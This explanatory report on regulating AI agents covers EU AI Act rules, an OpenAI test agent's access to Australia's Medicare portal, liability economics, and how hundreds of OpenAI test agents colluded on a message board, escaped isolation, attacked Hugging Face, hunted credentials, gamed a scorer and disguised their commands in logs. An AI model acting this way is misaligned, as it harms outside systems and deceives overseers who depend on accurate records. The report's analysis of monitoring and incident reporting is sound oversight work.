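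The transparency rules have applied since 2 August, and the Commission published its guidelines on them in November. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the guidelines define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. An employer that doesn't control the model can therefore still be a deployer.

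Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by demanding access to the most advanced ones. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, while the lead drafters of the code's safety chapter want an AI safety unit of 100. If the office assistant's vendor trained the model itself, the AI Office would enforce any high-risk duties. Otherwise, a national authority usually would, and most national authorities probably have less experience of testing AI agents.

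The technical standards are late. A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing them to turn general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into procedures that companies can follow, and was aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Its members come largely from industry. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy gives metrics and methods but sets no minimum level of accuracy.

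This delay was a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's high-risk duties will therefore not apply to the employer's use of the assistant for hiring until December 2027, though data protection and discrimination law already apply. Systems on the market by a cut-off date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly, so an agent whose vendor keeps adding tools may not stay exempt for long.

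### Amending the Act or explaining it

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) want to start by clarifying the Act. They ask the standards committee to explain how companies can meet the requirements on oversight, data and accuracy when an agent's tasks are open-ended. They want the AI Office to tell model providers which uses in agents count as "foreseeable", what adequate protection against loss of control looks like, and who deals with harm that arises only when agents interact. Most of these questions are about what existing rules mean, so guidance can answer them, and guidance is easier to revise than a law. The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the eight areas without a full amendment if certain conditions are met.

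However, guidance can't create duties that the Act leaves out. It can't require private employers to assess the effects on applicants' rights, or require providers to manage the risk of harms they couldn't reduce through design. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue for a larger change, which would move oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools. The Act's separate rules for models and systems don't single out this layer.

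William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, a consumer-law bill of 11 November that would cover software able to conclude contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm all purchases, some or none. If a merchant pays the agent's provider to propose a deal, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. The rule would apply to contracts for anything except financial services, so nobody would have to list the agent's uses in advance. It wouldn't protect the firm with the purchasing agent, because the firm isn't a consumer, but legislators could write similar rules for agents that send payments or reject applicants.

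The best course is probably to issue guidance first and then pass a short amendment. Companies need answers about the existing rules well before December 2027, and another general revision could leave them waiting again. The amendment could add the missing duties, such as requiring deployers to adopt the oversight measures that a provider specifies. There is still time, since the Omnibus took about seven months from proposal to adoption. But the Omnibus mainly delayed and simplified duties, and giving employers new ones would probably meet more opposition.

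## Regulating after the event: the Medicare portal breach of 2026

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to assess their products before release. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website for figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The Australian government could therefore respond only afterwards.

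### From access to disclosure

OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. With the main public events added, the sequence in Australian time is:

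| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
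| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations for reform |

The usual figure for the delay, 84 days, appears in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of OpenAI's email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI recorded the breach after 54 days and took another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The company said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam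 Altman, about a week earlier.

The breach did little direct harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. The agent had read aggregate statistics and parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file on the server. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

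At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had promised to notify affected parties immediately. By then it had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*.

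The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. These rules would come too late for the Medicare case. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A prosecution would also have been difficult, because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

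### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the American legal economist Steven Shavell asked when liability, the threat of having to pay for harm, works less well than a safety rule set in advance. In the ideal case, liability needs no official to decide what is safe, because a firm that always pays in full for the harm it causes will buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

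Suppose that a firm has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would remove the danger. The safeguard prevents an average of $2 million of harm, so the firm should buy it. Whether it does depends on what it expects to pay otherwise:

| Situation | Expected yearly payment without the safeguard | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm always pays in full | $2 million | Yes |
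| The firm has only $40 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Victims make a successful claim in 40% of cases | $0.8 million | No |
| Both problems apply | $0.32 million | No |

The firm's ability to pay and its chance of being sued are two of Shavell's four conditions. When either is low, a rule requiring the safeguard works better than liability.

The other two usually favour liability. One is knowledge. A regulator who wrongly believes that the chance of harm is 0.5% will value the safeguard at $500,000 and won't require it, but the firm may know the true figure. The other is the cost of running each system. Inspecting 1,000 firms at $20,000 each costs $20 million a year, even if none of them would have harmed anyone. Lawsuits cost money only after harm, and there will be few of them if the threat of being sued makes firms careful.

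In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew far more than any official about the agent, which the public had never used. That is a reason to let the company choose its safeguards and hold it responsible for the result. But OpenAI discovered the breach only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it reviewed billions of training and test runs. Shavell allows that a regulator can know more than firms about a risk when discovering it takes research that no single firm would pay for. Services Australia was better placed than OpenAI to know about the flaw in its own portal, but had also missed it.

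OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage, which was mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, from the *Guardian*, as saying that companies this rich are almost impossible to fine enough and that their leaders should be criminally liable. On Shavell's reasoning, a fine only has to make carelessness more expensive than care, even if a rich company would barely notice it. If a breach does $1 million of harm and one in ten comes to light, a fine of $10 million gives the company the right incentive on average. If only one in 1,000 comes to light, the fine would have to be $1 billion, which a court would be unlikely to impose for a minor breach.

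Liability's greatest weakness in this case was the low chance that anyone would bring a claim. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, so Australia might never have known about it if OpenAI had not disclosed it. No patient had suffered a loss to sue over. A company in this position even has a reason not to search its own records, because doing so can only create liability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents targeted a wiki in Germany, only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such behaviour.

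Regulating agents before an incident and responding after one both take administrative work. Officials could not approve billions of runs one at a time, but they could require a developer to monitor any agent that can reach the internet, and check once or twice a year that the developer is doing so. Responding to the breach also took a taskforce and a review by several agencies, even though its direct effects were minor.

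Together, the conditions support a fairly narrow set of advance rules, covering monitoring and disclosure, with liability for everything else. Shavell also favoured combining rules with liability. He thought a firm that had met the regulator's minimum should still be liable for harm, because otherwise it would have no reason to do more.

### Where acting afterwards falls short

**Late detection.** A reporting duty normally starts when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI had reported the breach five days after recording it, Australia would have known on 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did, but the first 54 days of the delay would have remained. During those 54 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it, including criminals looking for a way into government systems. Only monitoring the agent while it ran, or better detection at Services Australia, could have shortened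 that period.

There was no doubt that OpenAI was responsible for the agent, because it had trained the agent, set its task and kept a record of what it did. Attribution is usually harder. If a small company had run an agent on another developer's model and kept no records, the portal's logs might have led only to a rented server. Even with the operator known, a court would have to decide how much of the loss came from the agent and how much from the portal's weak security. The same kind of question would arise if the firm with the purchasing agent ignored a warning about forged emails and then sued its vendor.

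**Irreversible harm.** Services Australia can repair its portal, and it matters little whether someone saw a file of aggregate statistics. A leak of patient records would have been more serious, because no court can make a medical history secret again. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists an earlier Australian breach of this kind, the 2022 theft of data on about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank, including health claims.

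A cyberattack can cause losses larger than a firm can pay. An attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription company, exposed information about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency. Compensating each person just A$100 would have cost A$1.29 billion, which an insolvent company can't pay.

Since 2018, Australia has required organisations to report data breaches that are likely to cause serious harm to the people affected, as OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* describes. Legislators had stolen personal records in mind. In the Medicare case, no personal data appears to have leaked, and the company that knew about the breach was the one whose agent had caused it.

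The 2027 bill could have a similar gap if it deals mainly with large developers whose agents break into computers. It might then miss harms that involve no break-in, such as a purchasing agent paying €400,000 to a fraudster overnight. However, *AI in Australia's interests*, a statement by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised national AI standards before the government disclosed the breach. The government's proposed duties also go beyond intrusions and include managing serious risks and publishing safety frameworks. The breach probably affected the bill's timing and emphasis more than the decision to legislate.

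### The case for waiting

Rules written early can target dangers that never materialize. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This was a company's temporary decision and did little damage. If a legislature had passed a licensing law because of the same fear, developers would have had to comply with it for years, and officials would have spent their time on a model that hobbyists soon surpassed.

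The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for learning from experience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to a new technology even when it improves quickly. That would give governments time to see what actually goes wrong. They oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They would put most of the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and into collecting better evidence through measures such as incident reporting.

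Aviation is the best example of incidents supplying that evidence. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington and the controllers understood a clearance differently, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

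The American aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports, mostly about flights on which nobody was hurt. A committee could not have produced this record by trying to imagine the dangers of flying.

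Resilience also has the advantage of working against any attacker. A repaired portal keeps out criminals as well as OpenAI's agents, so nobody has to predict which will try first. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, found in April that existing defences still slow AI-assisted attacks if organisations implement them properly. One model it described often got stuck when a network was divided into separate parts.

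The Medicare breach also shows that resilience takes a lot of preparation. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes mandatory advice, issued a few weeks before the breach, that told government agencies to fix neglected security basics. IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* reports that an earlier national audit had found Services Australia's procedures for responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective". OpenAI's warning went unread for almost 36 hours. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says attackers now take about ten hours to exploit a newly found flaw, whereas before AI they took about two and a half years. At that speed, an attacker could have exploited a flaw a full day before anyone opened the email.

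Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption fits this case poorly because no customer had adopted the agent. It reached a foreign government's files during a test, so the years organisations usually take to introduce a technology gave Australia no protection. Aviation is only partly an example of regulating after the event, since regulators also certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. A plane crash is also obvious, whereas an AI developer has to search its records to find out that something went wrong.

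The case for waiting to regulate is strongest when harms are visible, limited and repairable. It would have been reasonable to learn what rules were needed from an agent's mistakes with public statistics. Waiting would be much less reasonable for an agent that could shut down a hospital's systems, because patients would have to die before regulators had evidence for a rule.

### Instruments between the two

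Governments can use several measures before a disaster without anyone having to predict it in detail. Incident reporting is the least burdensome. The EU code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. California's 15-day reporting rule covers only a short list of grave events, so the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. In Australia, companies still decide whether to report, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged when they told parliament they would welcome a duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

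A good reporting rule should name a recipient as well as a deadline, since the prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email reached Services Australia. It should also specify which incidents to report. If a developer ran a billion tasks a year and reported one in a million, the government would receive 1,000 reports a year from that company alone, close to the 1,205 data-breach notices that all Australian organisations filed in 2025. The government's review recommended covering near misses too, which would increase the number of reports but catch cases like the United flight.

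The review also suggested protecting companies that disclose, because they will report more if doing so doesn't expose them to punishment. Full amnesty would let a careless developer escape liability by filing a report, but without any protection, companies would benefit from not looking for problems. Aviation's compromise of protecting prompt reports of honest mistakes seems a sensible model, provided that the company still has to compensate anyone it harmed.

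Mandatory insurance covers damages that a firm couldn't pay itself. Owners of American nuclear power stations must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a shared fund that raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Insurance can also give developers a financial reason to monitor their agents. Suppose a developer has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $50 million loss if it monitors its agents and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Fair premiums would be $100,000 and $500,000 a year, so monitoring would save a developer $400,000. But if half of developers monitor and the insurer can't tell which ones, it has to charge everyone $300,000, and monitoring doesn't lower a developer's premium.

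Insurers of AI agents have few past losses to study. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers can bear many unrelated losses much more easily than one shared loss, so they might exclude the event that the law was meant to make them cover.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless. This is useful when outsiders can't see how a developer trained or supervised its agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, comes close to strict liability. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury or damage to private property. Such a law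 would not have covered the Medicare breach, for three separate reasons: OpenAI had not put the agent on the market, the victim was a government, and nobody was injured.

Audits are the only one of these measures that could have found the problem before June. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor who applied the same approach to OpenAI last spring could have asked which training runs had internet access and who was watching them. She would not have needed to foresee that an agent would look for Medicare statistics. But auditors might check whether a policy exists without testing whether it works.

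Australia is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply after harm but depend on what the company did before it. A developer would commit a crime if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. For AI agents, prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company knew about the intrusion. They would still have to find out that it had happened, and regulators and auditors would have to develop a standard for "reasonable steps" before the first case reached court.

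## What earlier assessments foresaw of the Hugging Face breach of 2026

The Medicare breach came to light because of a larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI and outside researchers had assessed similar agents in the months before, and some of their forecasts fit what happened much better than others.

### The breach

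The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to find out how much its models could do. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time.

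OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But from 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

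The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding the solutions online.

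According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after the disclosure, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period the investigators studied and could remove non-public information. The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the public has to rely largely on the company for that.

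### The warnings inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own documents give the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service |
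| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; responders find the intrusion and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |

In early July, the responders treated the problem as a security flaw. They blocked the routes the agents had used, revoked the agents' credentials and notified the software's maker. This would have been a sensible response to an ordinary intruder, but the agents that OpenAI started on 7 July had the same tendencies as the earlier ones and found another route within a day.

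OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Other employees had seen it in May and June. If their observations had reached the people who decided to resume testing, OpenAI could have prevented the attack without forecasting anything.

### What counts as foresight

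Almost any warning can look prophetic after the event, so a forecast should count as a success only if it had a date, was specific enough to turn out wrong, and could have changed a decision.

Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper named two mechanisms that appeared in July, but it fails this test because it didn't predict when they would appear or in what kind of system. It couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to resume testing on 7 July. The first mechanism was reward hacking, which the agents showed by putting most of their effort into fooling the scorer. The second was the pursuit of instrumental goals. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected information, access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

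### Foreseen and acted on

OpenAI expected that an agent under test might try to reach the internet, so it ran ExploitGym in an isolated environment. It had tested the isolation, but the agents got past it using flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI had depended on too few barriers, and it now plans to use several independent ones so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out.

OpenAI also prepared for customers who might misuse its models. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 26 June, describes more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching automatically for ways to trick the models. OpenAI later found that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Those safeguards weren't running because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

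### Foreseen and not acted on

The June system card also contained a fairly good forecast of how the agents would misbehave. OpenAI had replayed the beginnings of real coding sessions with Sol and simulated its tools' responses. Another model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than its predecessor did. This level covers actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as getting around security controls. In one real session, Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

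OpenAI suspected that the cause was Sol's greater persistence when it reasoned for a long time. In July, agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the message board. The forecast was dated and specific, and could have changed a decision. The card recommended that users supervise Sol on long tasks, but OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym agents.

However, the replay method started from employees' ordinary coding sessions, so it couldn't show what hundreds of agents would do if given impossible tasks and a way to contact each other. No action in the study reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan.

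The impossible tasks were another missed warning. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and this group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. The calculation is (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700).

The ratio doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the cooperation, since agents stuck on them probably also worked for longer. But GPT-5 had cheated much less on contradictory coding tasks when it could refer them to a person. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or given its agents a similar option.

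METR made the closest forecast by an outside group. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust against efforts to stop it. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, repeats the finding about small deployments.

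The July agents don't fit the definition exactly, because OpenAI had launched them. But they spent five days on projects it knew nothing about, and many of their runs ended on 12 July without OpenAI trying to stop them. The word "plausibly" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, but a developer could still have responded to it by monitoring every internal agent that had tools, including those in tests. The warning about sandboxes and monitoring in OpenAI's own safety framework was another reason to do so.

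The June systems-safety study by Carlucci and colleagues had identified slow monitoring as a problem and found no one named in public documents who could pause a model. Both problems mattered in the July breach, but the study described an imaginary company and appeared only weeks earlier. It is better evidence that the method finds real weaknesses than that OpenAI ignored a warning.

### Not foreseen

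Nobody appears to have forecast that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves. Singapore's framework and the EU code had both listed collusion between agents as a possibility, but neither described agents in separate tests building their own means of communication. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that one of METR's investigators got wrong when she joined the inquiry, including the number of agents, the amount of messaging and the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks to help others. These were only one person's expectations, but she works on this kind of risk.

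The cooperation also explains why the June system card was so reassuring about hacking. The card reported that Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", and OpenAI repeated this finding when it made the model generally available. Yet OpenAI's technical report says that the agents attacked "hardened production environments" in July. The card may still have been right about Sol, since another model did most of the work, and it warned that its results were only a lower bound. But it assessed what a model could do in a test, and the July agents built on discoveries made by agents in other tests.

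An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them:

| Arrangement | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0001% |
| 700 agents that don't communicate | 0.07% |
| 700 agents that share every discovery | 99.7% |

If agents can communicate, each of the three discoveries can come from a different agent, instead of one agent having to make them all. Real agents are less independent than this, and those in July often got in each other's way. But METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results alone.

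The agents' attempts to falsify their own records were also new to the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent disguised which command it was running. These cases looked like small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in transcripts OpenAI gave it. Assessors need to settle this disagreement because they rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

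### When the assessment causes the harm

Companies test a model before release so that any harm happens where they can contain it. In July 2026, ExploitGym, a routine test of skill, put an outside company at risk. Cohen and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a realistic test might give an agent a real chance to escape, but they had in mind tests designed to offer that chance.

There is still good reason to test models without safeguards. Someone who steals a model or gets around its safeguards can use its full abilities, so a developer needs to know what they are. Filters that block dangerous requests would have spoiled OpenAI's measurement of hacking ability. But OpenAI also left out a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff, which could have run during the test without changing that ability.

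OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the breach. An alert also isn't enough by itself, since on 27 June staff received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

In a later experiment, using the instructions that OpenAI gives its public products together with the software around ChatGPT also reduced the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A test without them shows what a thief might do with the model but can greatly overstate how often a customer's agent would misbehave, so developers need separate tests for the two risks.

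Developers also need to assess the risks of a test before running it. They often choose safeguards after seeing what a model can do, but the model may need to be contained while they find out. They could start with containment suited to a model considerably more capable than the last one, and relax it if the results allow. An agent tested in very strict isolation may do worse than it would in an attacker's hands, because it lacks access to ordinary software. The choice is easier for the firm with the purchasing agent, which can test payments on a copy of the bank's system, provided that the copy has no connection to the real one.

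Bouke's audit of 22 published incidents somewhat supports this emphasis on containment. In 20 of them, the agent's surroundings allowed an action outside its limits to take effect. But incidents are more likely to become public when barriers fail, so the audit doesn't show how often they hold.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since measured how often agents exceed their limits. Business Standard's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%.

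Runs are the right unit to count because the 19 actions aren't independent failures. They averaged almost two per affected run, and an agent that has broken one rule may be more likely to break another. The interval allows only for chance variation in further runs with the same models, tasks and permissions. It doesn't apply to a customer's agent that has different instructions. If those instructions reduced misbehaviour a hundredfold, as in OpenAI's most favourable result, 8% would become 0.08%.

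A combined figure can also hide differences between models. If two models had 61 runs each and all ten failures came from one of them, that model's failure rate would be 16% and the other's would be zero. A buyer choosing between the two would need the separate figures.

The July breach shows a further problem with applying such a rate to many agents at once. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5% of the total. But METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of those quickly joined in. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether messages from other agents had reached them. To measure this effect, testers would have to let some agents encounter messages from others instead of running each agent separately.

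### Changes since July

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of agents at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have required staff to pause the run if they had classed the alert as one of the most serious. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

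In September, OpenAI went further and proposed safety cases before training continues. These are the structured arguments that Pistillo had wanted companies to publish. A safety case for restarting the tests on 7 July would have had to argue that the agents could neither contact each other nor reach the internet. The repairs would have supported that argument, but the sightings in May and June would have weakened it, because they showed that agents kept looking for new routes. The safety case would have helped only if its author or a reviewer knew about those sightings.

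An outside assessor could be such a reviewer. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the model that did most of the damage would never have had one. METR's pilot assessment in the spring examined companies' internal agents whether or not they were due for release, and in October METR proposed independent assessment of unreleased models. A permanent arrangement would need to improve on the pilot, which let any company withdraw without the public knowing. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

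Lack of access to models also makes incidents harder to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents and wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In August, METR's investigators couldn't run the main model behind the breach because OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented anyone from checking how the model would have behaved if it had been given a safe way to give up.

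A new forecast by Cotra meets most of the standard applied here. At the end of August, she predicted that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026, which would let it test that prediction before the six months are over.
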